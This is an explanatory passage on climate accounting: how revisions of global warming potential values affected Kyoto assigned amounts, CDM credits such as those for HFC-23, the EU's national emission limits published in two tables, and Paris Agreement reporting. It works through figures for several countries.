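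The figures are illustrative and do not show what any Party would have owed. They cover three gases, which made up about 98 per cent of reported emissions on average. The secretariat left out the fluorinated gases because not all Parties had reported them consistently. It also left out land use, which some Parties had to count in their base years. The data predate the commitment period, and countries kept correcting them. By the 2007 review, New Zealand's three-gas total for 1990 was 61,385 Gg, 0.4 per cent above the figure in the 2004 test.

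### Recounting one side only

If the Parties had adopted the 2001 values for emissions during the commitment period but left the assigned amounts unchanged, New Zealand's calculated emissions, at their 2001 level, would have risen by 2,010 Gg a year with no increase in the gases emitted. That is about 3.2 per cent of its yearly allowance. Over five years, New Zealand would have had to cut about 10 million tonnes or cover them with units from abroad. The corrections from the expert review changed its assigned amount by 0.1 million tonnes, a hundredth as much.

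On the same basis, the burden would have risen by 38,529 Gg a year for the United States and 339 Gg for Japan, or 0.6 and 0.03 per cent of their 1990 totals. The increase would have depended on each country's share of methane, not on its efforts to cut emissions. The opposite mistake, using new values for the allowance and old ones for emissions, would have given New Zealand an unearned 1,974 Gg a year.

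If the Parties had restated both allowances and emissions, most of the burden would have disappeared. New Zealand's allowance would have risen by 1,974 Gg a year and its emissions by 2,010 Gg, leaving it 36 Gg a year worse off. Its percentage growth in emissions would still have been lower, because the restated base is larger.

Restating both sides is not neutral for every country, though. Ukraine also had a target of 100 per cent, but its emissions were half their 1990 level, so it had a large surplus of units to sell. In the secretariat's figures, its 1990 total rises by 17,993 Gg and its 1998 total by 12,692 Gg, so its surplus would have grown by about 5,300 Gg a year. Ukraine could have sold those extra units without cutting emissions, and the buyers could have emitted more. According to the IISD, Samoa had complained at Kyoto that countries already below their 1990 levels could trade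 the difference as if it were a new reduction.

### What the freeze cost

By 2008 the frozen values were two IPCC reports out of date. The 2007 report put methane at 25 and nitrous oxide at 298, while the Kyoto accounts still used 21 and 310. Applying the 2007 values to New Zealand's reviewed three-gas figures raises the 1990 total by about 4,450 Gg, or 7.3 per cent, and the 2004 total by about 4,660 Gg, or 6.3 per cent. This lowers the calculated growth between those years from 21.3 to 20.2 per cent.

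Using the old warming potentials instead of the new ones made little difference to how far New Zealand was from its target. In 2004 its three-gas emissions exceeded the 1990 level by about 13,080 Gg under the old values and 13,280 Gg under the new ones. The 200 Gg difference is about 0.3 per cent of its base-year emissions. For judging whether a country had met its target, the old values were nearly as good as new values applied to both the baseline and later emissions, and much better than new values applied to later emissions alone.

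Fixing the values did more harm to decisions about which gas to cut. A Party that avoided a tonne of methane saved 21 units, when the IPCC's best estimate by then was 25. If a unit cost 10 dollars, a project that could avoid methane at 230 dollars a tonne would lose money under Kyoto's rules, even though at the newer value it would be cheaper than an equivalent cut in carbon dioxide. By the newer values, nitrous oxide projects earned about 4 per cent too much. How much these errors matter depends on how far one trusts the newer values, since 25 lay well inside the 1995 uncertainty range for methane.

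Changing the values mid-period would also have caused problems. Parties had already issued their units, and some had sold them. A restatement at the 2001 values would have meant issuing nearly 10 million more units to New Zealand and about 90 million more to Ukraine, after buyers had paid on the understanding that the supply was fixed. For a five-year period, the freeze looks like the better choice.

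The stronger complaint is that the rule fixing values when the targets were adopted prevented an update during the ten years before the period began. In 2001, no Party had issued any units and the secretariat had no final assigned amount on record for any Party, so governments could have moved to the 2001 values and recalculated every base year without disturbing a market. The rule protected the percentages that governments had negotiated, but a full recalculation would have kept those percentages and shifted most Parties' positions by half a percentage point or less.

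Units calculated with the old values could also be used after the period ended. The 2005 rules let a Party carry unused units from its assigned amount into the next period without limit, and project credits up to 2.5 per cent of the assigned amount. The rules included no step for converting these units to new values. A Party that avoided a tonne of methane in 2012 could save 21 units, but it would need 25 to cover a tonne emitted in 2013 if the next period used the 2007 values.

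The Parties had to review the values regularly, but this did little to shorten the delay, because a revision could only matter once governments were negotiating a new period. In its 2004 paper, the UNFCCC secretariat asked how and when Parties should take up new values. SBSTA began considering the subject in 2009, and in 2011 the Parties agreed on newer values for the period starting in 2013. They then asked SBSTA to assess the choice of metric for a third period. In 2016 SBSTA postponed that work until the Parties considered whether to have a third period, according to the UNFCCC's summary.

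## Kyoto's second period, 2013 to 2020, with new values and recalculated base years

The Parties to the Kyoto Protocol began choosing global warming potentials for the second commitment period in June 2008, five months into the first. Under the treaty, a revision applies only to targets adopted after it, so the Parties had to set the values first. They did so in December 2011, a year before they adopted the targets. Methane's value rose from 21 to 25, nitrous oxide's fell from 310 to 298, and HFC-23's rose from 11,700 to 14,800. The Parties also agreed to recalculate their base-year emissions to match.

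### The 2008 workshop

The working group negotiating the new targets held a workshop in Bonn on 7 June 2008. According to the chair's report, the UNFCCC's *Workshop on methodological issues* (2008), most participants accepted that the IPCC's 2007 values reflected the latest science. They also wanted to keep using GWPs, largely because Kyoto covers so many fluorinated gases. The participants had not yet agreed to use the 2007 values.

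Participants noted that new values could change a country's reported emissions, especially for countries that emit a lot of gases other than carbon dioxide. Some feared that GWPs already exaggerated the effect of those gases and so gave too much credit to projects that cut them. Participants also pointed out that the same value applied to methane from gas wells and from cows, which could affect some countries' targets.

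The report records no dissent from the condition that any new value would require the Parties to recalculate past emissions, including those of the base year. Participants applied the same condition to the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, a handbook of methods for estimating emissions, which the group was considering at the same time. Governments later adopted the new values and methods together, which makes it harder to tell the effect of the new values alone.

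### What the new values would do to trends

In August 2008, in its *Analysis of possible means to reach emission reduction targets*, the UNFCCC secretariat calculated the effect of changing the values. It worked out how each industrialised Party's emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide changed from 1990 to 2005 using the 1995 values, then again using the 2001 and 2007 values. Each calculation applied the same set of values to both years, so only the mix effect remained.

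The differences were small, ranging from −1.5 percentage points for Ukraine to +1 for Turkey. A negative difference means that the Party's emissions fell further, or grew less, when counted with the newer values.

The secretariat first printed the wrong chart for this result, repeating one about other time horizons whose scale ran from −15 to +15 points. Eight days later the UNFCCC issued a replacement with a scale from −2.0 to +1.5. A delegate who saw only the first chart would have thought the revision several times more disruptive than it was.

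Ukraine's result also shows how much the mix effect depends on the data. In the secretariat's 2004 test, which used the 2001 values and ended in 1998, restating both years made Ukraine's cut slightly smaller. In the 2008 analysis, restating them made the cut larger, so Ukraine's methane must have fallen faster than its total emissions between 1990 and 2005. In the earlier data, methane had fallen more slowly than the total. Ukraine may have cut more methane after 1998, or it may have corrected its older figures.

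Changing the time horizon from 100 years to 20 or 500 would have mattered much more, moving some Parties' trends by around 10 points either way. The secretariat illustrated this with a hypothetical country that concentrates on cutting methane. Its emissions fall by 15 per cent using methane's 100-year value of 21, and by 22 per cent using its 20-year value of 56. Some participants at the June workshop had already asked to keep the existing approach to the time horizon, and the Parties did.

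The effect on a country's total was largest for New Zealand, at +4.5 per cent. The text of the analysis presents this as a change in total emissions, but the chart behind it plots each Party's share of all industrialised countries' emissions. The figure is lower than the 6.3 per cent by which the 2007 values raise New Zealand's own 2004 total because the total for the whole group also rose, by less than 2 per cent.

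The secretariat also listed three ways to deal with a changing atmosphere. The Parties could keep the old values, adopt the latest ones for every year, or give each year its own values. It assessed only the second option, though it acknowledged that the latest values probably fit neither the base year nor the target years.

### Two sets of values in brackets

By November 2009 the negotiators had a draft sentence that left open which set of global warming potential values to use. The UNFCCC's *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of emissions by sources* (2009), a paper by the co-chair of the talks in Barcelona, gives the 1995 and 2007 values as bracketed alternatives in otherwise identical wording.

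The choice of values was tied to whether Kyoto should cover new gases. The 1995 report had no values for some of them, such as nitrogen trifluoride, which is used to make flat screens and whose production had grown quickly since the 1990s. Under the co-chair's paper, if the Parties kept the 1995 values and added new gases, they would take the missing values from the 2007 report. This would have put gases on two slightly different scales, because the two reports used different estimates for carbon dioxide. A compute table written before chips had 4-bit circuits would similarly have no value for them.

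In April, the UNFCCC's *Documentation to facilitate negotiations among Parties* (2010) still had the alternatives in brackets. Much of the surrounding text had no brackets. Under that text, the Parties had to recalculate the base year, any later revision could apply only to later commitment periods, and SBSTA was asked to begin a review of the measure by 2015. The negotiators had apparently agreed on how a change of values would work before they agreed to change them.

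Negotiators agreed on the values at Durban in December 2011. The UNFCCC's *Consideration of further commitments for Annex I Parties under the Kyoto Protocol* (2011), the text that the working group sent for adoption as decision 4/CMP.7, uses the 100-year global warming potentials from the IPCC's 2007 report. It cites a column of a table in the IPCC's list of corrections, because the original 2007 table omitted values for some gases. It also adds nitrogen trifluoride to the gases covered.

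The decision repeats the rule that a revision of GWP values applies only to commitment periods adopted after it, and extends the rule to replacing GWPs with another measure. It also requires Parties to recalculate their whole series of past emissions, including the base year.

### The new allowances

Governments adopted the second-period targets at Doha in December 2012, aiming for a combined cut of at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels. The formula for the assigned amount stayed the same, except that the factor of 5 became 8 because the period lasted eight years (UNFCCC, *Reporting, accounting and review requirements relating to the second commitment period*).

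As in 1997, negotiators knew how much each gas would count while they bargained over the percentages. The IPCC published its next set of values in 2013, the period's first year. The main list gave methane a value of 28, but countries had to use 25 in their Kyoto accounts until the end of 2020.

The Doha amendment also limited the surplus a Party could gain from high base-year emissions. If a Party's assigned amount exceeded eight times its average yearly emissions in 2008 to 2010, it had to cancel the difference. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990, took a target of 76 per cent of that level, and emitted 45 million tonnes a year in 2008 to 2010. Its assigned amount for the eight years would be 608 million tonnes, but eight times its 2008 to 2010 average is 360 million, so it would have to cancel 248 million.

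The limit changes how much a country like Ukraine gains from restating its baseline. Under the first-period rules, restating both years would have given Ukraine several million extra units a year to sell. Once the limit applies, the number of units the country keeps no longer depends on its 1990 figure, but on its average emissions for 2008 to 2010 and the values used to calculate them. If those emissions were left in the old values while emissions after 2013 used the new ones, a Party with a lot of methane would lose part of its allowance only because the values differed. Because the Parties decided to recalculate every year since the base year, and not only the base year, figures for 2008 to 2010 were available in the new values.

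### Inventories and reviewers

Industrialised countries also report their emissions each year under the UNFCCC itself. The Durban decision had encouraged a consistent approach across the treaties. In 2013 the Conference of the Parties followed it with decision 24/CP.19, which required industrialised Parties to use the 2007 values and the IPCC's 2006 methods, starting with their 2015 submissions (UNFCCC, 2016).

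Countries submit inventories about two years after the emissions they cover, so the change in values fell between the two Kyoto periods. The 2014 submissions ended with 2012, the last year of the first period, and the 2015 submissions were the first to include 2013. Each new submission recalculates every year back to 1990, so the same emissions had two published totals. New Zealand reported 2012 emissions of 76,048 Gg in its 2014 submission and 82,078 Gg in its 2015 submission. The first period's targets and units still used the 1995 values.

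The 2016 guidance is for experts who review the progress reports industrialised countries submit every two years. Reviewers check that each report agrees with the country's annual inventory. They don't re-examine the inventory or compare the new trend with the one in the previous report. Under the guidance, they should also be aware of the new methods when they judge how far policies and other factors have influenced emissions.

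According to the guidance, a country might reasonably want to recalculate its target if the revision changed its emissions totals for the base year and the latest year by different proportions. Of the 32 progress reports that the secretariat had received, only four updated the description of the target. Bulgaria and Romania were correcting earlier entries, and Belarus and Poland had changed their targets for other reasons.

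The guidance compares the 2014 and 2015 submissions of Australia, the European Union, New Zealand and Russia to show the size of the change. It suggests that the new GWPs for methane and nitrous oxide were one of the main reasons that most totals rose. The new values raise methane's contribution to a total by 19 per cent and lower nitrous oxide's by 3.9 per cent. In Australia's old inventory, methane made up 27.8 per cent of 1990 emissions and nitrous oxide 4.4 per cent. The new values alone should therefore raise the total by about 5.1 per cent (0.278 × 19 − 0.044 × 3.9), but the reported rise was 3.2 per cent.

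The table applies the same sum to all four. It leaves out land use and the small effect of fluorinated gases.

| Party | Rise in 1990 total, new GWPs alone | Rise in 1990 total, as reported | Change 1990–2012, 2014 inventory | Same, with new GWPs alone | Change 1990–2012, 2015 inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5.1% | 3.2% | +31.0% | +29.3% | +28.4% |
| European Union | 1.7% | 1.0% | −19.2% | −19.5% | −19.7% |
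| New Zealand | 7.9% | 10.0% | +25.4% | +24.0% | +23.0% |
| Russia | 3.1% | 17.0% | −31.8% | −31.2% | −27.4% |

The guidance's explanation accounts for less than a fifth of the increase in Russia's 1990 total. The estimate of Russia's 1990 methane emissions nearly doubled in CO2 equivalent, but methane's new GWP accounts for a rise of only 19 per cent. Most of the remaining increase must come from a higher estimate of the amount of methane emitted, which rose by roughly 58 per cent in tonnes. Changes in methods and data shifted Russia's trend by almost 4 percentage points, and the new GWPs shifted it by about half a point.

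Forests could matter even more. New Zealand's 1990 total, including land use, rose by 62.7 per cent between the two submissions, from 23,391 to 38,066 Gg. More than half of that increase came from land use, where the new GWPs would have had little effect because most of the emissions and removals are carbon dioxide.

Neither New Zealand nor Russia took a Kyoto target for the second period, so these changes affected only their reports under the UNFCCC. The European Union took a target of 80 per cent of base-year emissions. Its reported 1990 total rose by 53,890 Gg, which adds about 345 million tonnes to an eight-year allowance (53,890 × 0.8 × 8). Its reported 2012 total rose by 18,480 Gg, or 148 million tonnes over eight years at that level. The Union would therefore have about 197 million tonnes more room under its target without emitting any less, a gain of about half a per cent of the allowance.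 The new GWPs account for roughly half of that gain. This is only an illustration, since some base years differ from 1990 and emissions did not stay at their 2012 level.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The new values made a larger difference to the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), under which projects in developing countries earned credits that industrialised countries could buy to help meet their Kyoto targets. Credits have no base year that can be recalculated to offset most of a revision, so a higher GWP for a gas means more credits for the same reduction in that gas.

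The Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) settled which values to use in September 2012. According to its *EB 69 Summary* (2012), the updated values apply to all reductions achieved from 1 January 2013. Reductions up to the end of 2012 stayed in the 1995 values, so a project that waited until 2014 to claim credits for work it did in 2012 would not gain from the delay.

Take a chemical plant that destroys 100 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, ignoring the small emissions from the destruction itself:

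- In 2012 it earns 100 × 11,700, or 1,170,000 credits.
- In 2013 it earns 100 × 14,800, or 1,480,000 credits.

From 2013, a plant that destroys 100 tonnes of HFC-23 a year earns 1,480,000 credits instead of 1,170,000, an increase of 26.5 per cent for the same amount of gas. If its reporting year runs from July 2012 to June 2013 and it destroys 50 tonnes in each half, it earns 585,000 credits for the first half and 740,000 for the second. A project that prevents 1,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide goes from 310,000 credits to 298,000, a fall of 3.9 per cent, and a landfill that captures 1,000 tonnes of methane goes from 21,000 to 25,000.

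HFC-23 was already the mechanism's largest single source of credits. I4CE (2014), a French climate economics institute, reports that 19 HFC-23 projects, mostly in China and India, had earned about a third of all credits issued by January 2014, and lists destroying the gas among the cheapest ways to cut emissions under the scheme. The revision therefore gave its biggest increase to projects that needed little extra incentive.

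A high value can also give factories a reason to produce the gas. If a plant makes 3 kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 kilograms of the refrigerant HCFC-22, each tonne of refrigerant brings 351 credits at the old value and 444 at the new one. The rules reduced this risk by excluding new plants, and in 2011 governments again put off deciding whether to admit them, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 update* (2011).

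The extra credits became available shortly before their main market closed to them. According to the same newsletter, the European Union would bar HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from May 2013, four months after the new value took effect. Sixteen member states had also extended the ban to their national targets for sectors outside that market, such as farming and transport.

In 2013 the IPCC revised its value for HFC-23 again. Its main list put the gas at 12,400, much closer to the old 11,700 than to the 2007 value of 14,800. Because the rules kept the 2007 values for the whole period, the plant in the example would earn 240,000 more credits in 2014 than it would at the 2013 value. A landfill project received 25 credits for each tonne of methane, although the latest value was 28. These differences are within the IPCC's uncertainty ranges, but buyers could use all the extra HFC-23 credits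 to cover real emissions.

### Units carried over from the first period

The UNFCCC secretariat warned in a 2008 analysis that changing the global warming potential values would require rules for units carried over from the first period, including unused allowance units and credits from projects that began before 2013. The 2005 rules allowed for new values, since they define units by the 1997 values "or as subsequently revised", but they included no method for converting older units.

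The Parties did not convert units from the first period, so a unit from 2012 still covered one tonne in 2013. At Doha they restricted the use of surplus units by placing them in a separate reserve, which a Party could draw on only if its second-period emissions exceeded its new assigned amount. This restriction addressed the number of old units, regardless of the gases behind them.

Who gained from this depended on the gas. Credits for preventing 1,000 tonnes of methane in 2012 would cover only 840 tonnes emitted in 2013, and credits for destroying 100 tonnes of HFC-23 would cover about 79 tonnes a year later. Credits for preventing 1,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide would cover 1,040 tonnes, allowing a small net increase in emissions.

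Converting the credits would have been possible, since each one comes from a known project and gas. But buyers had paid for one tonne per credit, and conversion would have raised the number of HFC-23 credits by more than a quarter. If these made up a third of all credits, the total supply would have risen by about 9 per cent, at a time when many governments already wanted fewer credits.

Allowance units would be harder to convert because nobody records which gas they stand for. The rise in each Party's total could serve as a conversion rate, but a unit from New Zealand would then be worth about 1.07 new units and a unit from Japan barely more than 1, even though both had traded at the same price. Leaving the units unconverted was cruder, but it kept them interchangeable.

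### No values for a third period

The second period ended on 31 December 2020 with no agreed values for the years after it. CDM rules required projects to use the values the Parties had adopted in 2011, and the meeting that might have given the CDM Executive Board new instructions had been postponed. The Board adopted a temporary rule, set out in *Global warming potential values under the temporary measures*. For reductions from 2021 onwards, each project had to use the lowest 100-year value for its gas in the IPCC's 1995, 2007 and 2013 reports.

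The resulting list combined 21 for methane and 11,700 for HFC-23 from the 1995 report, 22,800 for SF6 from the 2007 report, and 265 for nitrous oxide from the 2013 report. The Board left out the 2001 report, which had a lower SF6 value of 22,200. Choosing the lowest value for each gas from the other three reports reduced the risk that projects would earn too many credits while the question was open, but it distorted the comparison between gases. A tonne of nitrous oxide counted as much as 12.6 tonnes of methane, compared with 9.5 in the main 2013 list. Projects also had to accept any values that governments might adopt later.

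The gap did not last long in practice. The Parties then decided that projects could no longer claim CDM credits for reductions after 2020, as the CDM Executive Board's *Regulatory requirements under temporary measures for post-2020 cases* explains. Pending requests kept a provisional status, and their owners could apply to move them to the Paris Agreement's new crediting mechanism.

The Parties had meant to have new values ready in time, and their 2011 decision called for SBSTA's review to end with a recommended measure and set of values. SBSTA postponed the review in May 2016, five months after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. According to the UNFCCC, it agreed to resume the review only if the Parties began to consider a third Kyoto period. The Parties have never begun to consider one.

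## The European Union's two tables of national limits

The European Union also had to fit the 2007 global warming potentials into its own climate law. By March 2013 governments had agreed to the new values, but countries did not yet have to use them in their reports. That month the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to set yearly emission limits in tonnes for every member state up to 2020. It published the limits in two tables, one using the 1995 values and one using the 2007 values, with a clause fixing when the second table would replace the first.

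### A percentage in law, tonnes from the Commission

Power stations and heavy industry in the EU fall under a carbon market, in which companies must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 406/2009/EC* (2009), known as the Effort Sharing Decision, covered most other emissions, mainly from transport, buildings, farming and waste. It set each state a limit for 2020, between 20 per cent below and 20 per cent above its 2005 emissions, requiring richer states to cut emissions and allowing poorer ones to increase them.

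The states also had a binding limit for every year from 2013. For a state that had to cut, the 2013 limit was its average emissions in 2008 to 2010, and the later limits fell in a straight line to the 2020 figure. A state that exceeded its limit had its next year's limit reduced by 1.08 times the excess, and it could not sell spare allocation until it was back in compliance.

The Effort Sharing Decision contains no GWP values. It relies on the EU's separate reporting law to determine emissions in CO2 equivalent, so new values in that law would change every state's measured emissions at once. The limits in tonnes would stay the same unless someone recalculated them.

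Counting emissions in the 2007 values against a limit set in the 1995 values could have put Ireland over its limit. If its 2013 emissions had equalled its 2008 to 2010 average, they would have been 45.16 million tonnes in the 1995 values, the same as its limit, but 47.23 million tonnes in the 2007 values. Ireland would have been 2.06 million tonnes over and would have lost 2.23 million tonnes from its 2014 limit. It could have used credits from projects abroad, but only up to 4 per cent of its 2005 emissions, which is under 2 million tonnes a year. The same gap would have recurred every year.

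### The two tables

The European Commission's *Decision 2013/162* (2013) avoided this by running the same calculation twice on the same reviewed inventories. The limits below are for 2013, in million tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

| Member state | Limit in 1995 values | Limit in 2007 values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 9.74 | 9.81 | +0.8% |
| Germany | 487.10 | 495.73 | +1.8% |
| France | 397.93 | 408.76 | +2.7% |
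| Poland | 197.98 | 204.58 | +3.3% |
| Ireland | 45.16 | 47.23 | +4.6% |
| All 28 states | 2,816.96 | 2,892.27 | +2.7% |

These differences are level effects, and they mostly reflect methane, whose value rose by 19 per cent. Ireland's 4.6 per cent rise implies that methane made up about a quarter of the emissions under its limit, or somewhat more, since nitrous oxide's value fell. Luxembourg's 0.8 per cent implies a share of about 4 per cent. Despite Ireland's cattle, its limit rose by less than those of Cyprus (6.6 per cent), Romania, Bulgaria, Malta and Portugal, perhaps partly because of landfills in those countries.

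The overall rise of 2.7 per cent is larger than the 1.7 per cent that the new values alone add to the EU's economy-wide total for 1990. The carbon market covers a large amount of carbon dioxide and very little methane, so methane makes up a larger share of the emissions outside it.

The effort each state had to make hardly changed. Between 2013 and 2020 Ireland's limit falls by 17.0 per cent in the first table and 16.9 per cent in the second. The oddest case is Cyprus, whose limit falls by 0.7 per cent in the old values and rises by 0.4 per cent in the new ones. Its 2020 limit depends on its 2005 emissions and its 2013 limit on those of 2008 to 2010. Non-CO2 gases apparently made up a larger share of its emissions in 2005, which would explain the difference of about one percentage point.

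### When the second table took over

Under Article 2 of the decision, the second table would apply once an EU act required states to report their inventories in the 2007 values, starting with the first year for which they had to do so. That act was the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 666/2014* (2014), which came a year later and applied from 1 January 2015.

The 2015 inventories were the first to include 2013, the scheme's opening year, so the second table covered the whole period. The first table was never used to judge any state's compliance. The European Commission gives legal certainty as a reason for publishing both, because the new global warming potential values did not yet apply when the decision entered into force. If the reporting act had come a year or two late, the first table would have applied in the years in between, and emissions and limits would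 still have been calculated with the same values.

Switching early also let the EU avoid Kyoto's problem with carried-over units, which would otherwise have arisen because states could save unused allocation for later years or sell it to each other.

According to the European Commission's *Technical Information to the Climate Action Progress Report* (2015), late reporting software from the UNFCCC secretariat delayed the review of 2013 emissions. The Commission settled the final 2013 figures only in December 2016.

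### Plants that moved into the carbon market

From 2013 the carbon market covered more activities and gases. Emissions that moved into it no longer counted against a state's limit, so the limit had to fall by the same amount. Otherwise the state would have kept room for emissions that others now had to cover. In October 2013 the European Commission's *Implementing decision 2013/634* (2013) set out these deductions for each state and year.

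It also needed two tables, because some of the moved emissions were of gases other than carbon dioxide, so the size of the deduction depended on the GWPs too. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 206/2014* (2014) also changed the carbon market's monitoring rules.

Ireland's deduction for 2013 is 334,322 tonnes in both tables, which suggests that only carbon dioxide was involved. Belgium's falls by 1.3 per cent under the new values, from 4.05 to 4.00 million tonnes. The global warming potential of nitrous oxide fell by 3.9 per cent, so that gas may have made up about a third of the emissions behind Belgium's deduction. Slovakia's deduction falls by 15 per cent, far more than the change for nitrous oxide could explain, so something besides the conversion values must have changed in its figures.

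Mixing the tables would have done limited damage. If the Commission had subtracted a deduction in old values from a limit in new ones, Lithuania would have lost about 80,000 tonnes a year, or half a per cent of its limit. The deduction itself, which reflected a change in the emissions the limit covered, was 4.2 million tonnes, a quarter of the limit. That was about eight times the effect of the new GWPs, which had raised the limit by 3 per cent.

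### The 2017 revision

The second table accounted for the new conversion values but not for the change in inventory methods. The Commission had calculated both tables from inventories that followed the IPCC's 1996 guidelines, and the 2006 guidelines took effect at the same time as the new values.

The Commission compared the two and found that most states' relevant emissions differed by more than 1 per cent. Its draft amendment, *Commission Decision of XXX amending Decision 2013/162/EU* (2017), recalculated every state's limits for 2017 to 2020 from the newly reviewed data, using the same formula and the same 2007 GWPs. It left the limits for 2013 to 2016 unchanged, on the ground that states could no longer change their policies for those years.

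Comparing the amended table in the European Commission's *Commission Decision 2013/162/EU* (2013) with the two original tables can separate the effects. The figures are limits for 2020, in million tonnes.

| Member state | 1995 values | 2007 values | After 2017 revision | Effect of new GWPs | Effect of 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 8.32 | 8.38 | 8.36 | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| Germany | 437.57 | 445.86 | 431.13 | +1.9% | −3.3% |
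| Ireland | 37.48 | 39.27 | 37.94 | +4.8% | −3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 319.75 | 327.31 | 351.13 | +2.4% | +7.3% |
| Cyprus | 5.51 | 5.94 | 3.98 | +7.8% | −33.1% |

The revision of methods and data changed the limits of Germany, the United Kingdom and Cyprus more than the new GWPs had. Cyprus lost a third of its 2020 limit. The size of that correction also casts doubt on the earlier figure of 7.8 per cent for Cyprus, since the Commission had calculated it from the same old inventory.

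Leaving the first four years unchanged affected countries unevenly. The United Kingdom's limit was supposed to fall every year, but it rose from 345.4 million tonnes in 2016 to 360.6 million in 2017. Compared with extending the revised line back to 2013, the United Kingdom had about 65 million tonnes less room over the first four years, while Cyprus had about 6 million tonnes more, roughly a year and a half of its revised 2020 limit. A state could carry unused allocation forward, although the Commission capped this for large surpluses.

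The Commission's reason for not reopening those years makes sense for a state whose limit would have fallen, since the state could no longer change its past emissions. That reason is weaker for the United Kingdom, which would only have gained. But raising some past limits without lowering others would have loosened the EU's total, which may have been reason enough to leave them all unchanged.

### What the two tables depended on

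The main advantage was that the switch required no renegotiation. Parliament and the member states' governments had agreed on percentages, which the Commission could convert into tonnes using either set of values, with the approval of a committee of national officials. Each state could see from the start what its limit would be before and after the switch, so it had little reason to fight over the timing.

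The two tables worked because the Commission already knew the next set of values and was unsure only when EU reporting would adopt them. The IPCC's 2013 values came too late for a third table, and no government had agreed to use them. A rule that recalculated the limits whenever the reporting values changed would also have covered any later revision, but states would not have known their limits in tonnes in advance.

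The Commission also needed expert-reviewed emissions data from every state, broken down by gas, for 2005 and for 2008 to 2010. Without the breakdown, it could only have scaled each limit by some average, and the 2.7 per cent average would have been far too high for Luxembourg and too low for Ireland. Similarly, a regulator could publish a compute cap at two conversion rates, but if the cap were based on developers' past use, the regulator would need logs of how many operations each developer had done in each number format.

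The EU's emissions under the scheme were 16.3 per cent below 2005 levels in 2020, against a target of around 10 per cent. Every state met its obligations in every year, some with the help of saved or purchased allocations. States with that much room had little reason to challenge a conversion table, so the scheme tested the table less than a tighter cap would have.

### The limits for 2021 to 2030

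For the next decade the EU needed only one table. A 2018 regulation again set percentages relative to 2005, and in May 2020 the Commission put the 2013 report's values into its reporting rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/2126* (2020), adopted that December, two weeks before the decade began, used those values from the start for all the limits and for the 2005 emissions to which the percentages apply.

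The Commission may have left one figure in the old values. To account for the carbon market's wider coverage, it calculated a 2005 equivalent of the deductions it had published in 2013. The newer of those two tables uses the 2007 values, and the description of this step mentions no conversion, although nitrous oxide's value had since fallen by 11 per cent. Any error would be very small for most states.

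The new limits are hard to compare with the old ones. Ireland's rose from about 37.7 million tonnes in 2020, after the carbon market deduction, to 43.5 million in 2021. The new GWPs can explain only a small part of this increase, because methane's value rose by 12 per cent while nitrous oxide's fell. Most of it must come from the new starting point, which was each state's average emissions in 2016 to 2018 rather than its old limit for 2020.

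The regulation also scheduled the kind of update that the Commission made in 2017. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/895* (2026) reset the limits for 2026 to 2030 using reviewed inventories for 2021 to 2023. Ireland's limit rose from 36.8 million tonnes in 2025 to 38.1 million in 2026 and then falls to 27.7 million in 2030, while Sweden's dropped from 27.3 million in 2025 to 25.5 million in 2026. The decision has no second table based on the IPCC's 2021 values, so if the EU moved its reporting to those values before 2030, the Commission would have to recalculate the limits again.

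## The Paris Agreement, with common values for reports and mixed values in national targets

In December 2018, two years before Kyoto's second period ended, the Parties to the Paris Agreement agreed to use the global warming potentials from the IPCC's fifth assessment report (2013) in their emissions reports, which are 28 for methane and 265 for nitrous oxide. Each Party writes its own target, and the Parties did not agree on common values for targets. In 2024, about a third of them had targets that used older values.

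### Targets with no common formula

Under Kyoto, governments could recalculate every assigned amount with the same formula when the values changed. Paris has no assigned amounts, and the Parties have promised different kinds of things. The UNFCCC (2024) reviewed 168 NDCs from 195 Parties and found several types of target, often combined in one document:

- 37 per cent of Parties promised a cut from a base-year level, of anything from 7.2 to 88 per cent.
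- 46 per cent promised a cut below a "business as usual" forecast, or a cut in emissions per unit of economic output.
- 51 per cent included strategies and plans suited to their circumstances, such as a share of renewable energy.
- 2 per cent set a budget for their emissions over several years, which comes closest to a Kyoto assigned amount.

The starting points vary too. Twenty-three per cent measure their progress from 1990, and 62 per cent from a year between 2000 and 2020.

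A new GWP affects each type of target differently. A Party with a base-year target has to recalculate one past year, gas by gas. A Party that measures itself against business as usual has to recalculate its forecast, which it can do only if it still has the forecast for each gas. Targets for renewable energy and targets that cover only carbon dioxide don't depend on GWPs. Every Party's target covers carbon dioxide, and about nine in ten also cover methane and nitrous oxide, but only 35 per cent cover SF6.

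Under Kyoto, a Party had to cover any emissions above its target with units. A Paris Party must report its emissions and account for its target, but it forfeits nothing if it falls short. A change of values can therefore make a country look better or worse without making it give up any units.

### The four decisions

Governments settled the values through three decisions by the Parties to the Paris Agreement (labelled CMA) and one by the wider membership of the UNFCCC (labelled CP).

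According to the UNFCCC, paragraph 37 of the annex to decision 18/CMA.1, from December 2018, requires Parties to report their totals using the 100-year values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, or from a later IPCC report once the Parties have agreed on them. The Kyoto Protocol also required agreement on new values, but paragraph 37 has no equivalent of the Kyoto rule that protected targets already adopted. If the Parties agreed on new values, they would use them even in reports on targets they had set years earlier.

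The Parties partly filled this gap at the same session with decision 4/CMA.1, the UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section* (2018). It requires a Party to name in its NDC the metrics it used and to explain when it might update the figures its target refers to. When the Party later accounts for the target, it must use the values from decision 18/CMA.1 and keep its metrics, data sources and methods consistent with those behind the target.

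A Party may also make technical changes to its reference point, such as the base-year total. These should reflect either changes in its inventory or improvements in accuracy that keep the method consistent, and the Party must report them openly. For example, a government can raise its 2005 figure because a better survey has found more cattle, but not because the target has become hard to reach.

Together, these rules require a Party with an older target to account in the fifth report's values while staying consistent with a target it calculated in other values. The natural way to do both is to restate the reference point, but the guidance contains no formula for this. The guidance also binds Parties only from their second NDC onwards, and applying it to the first is optional.

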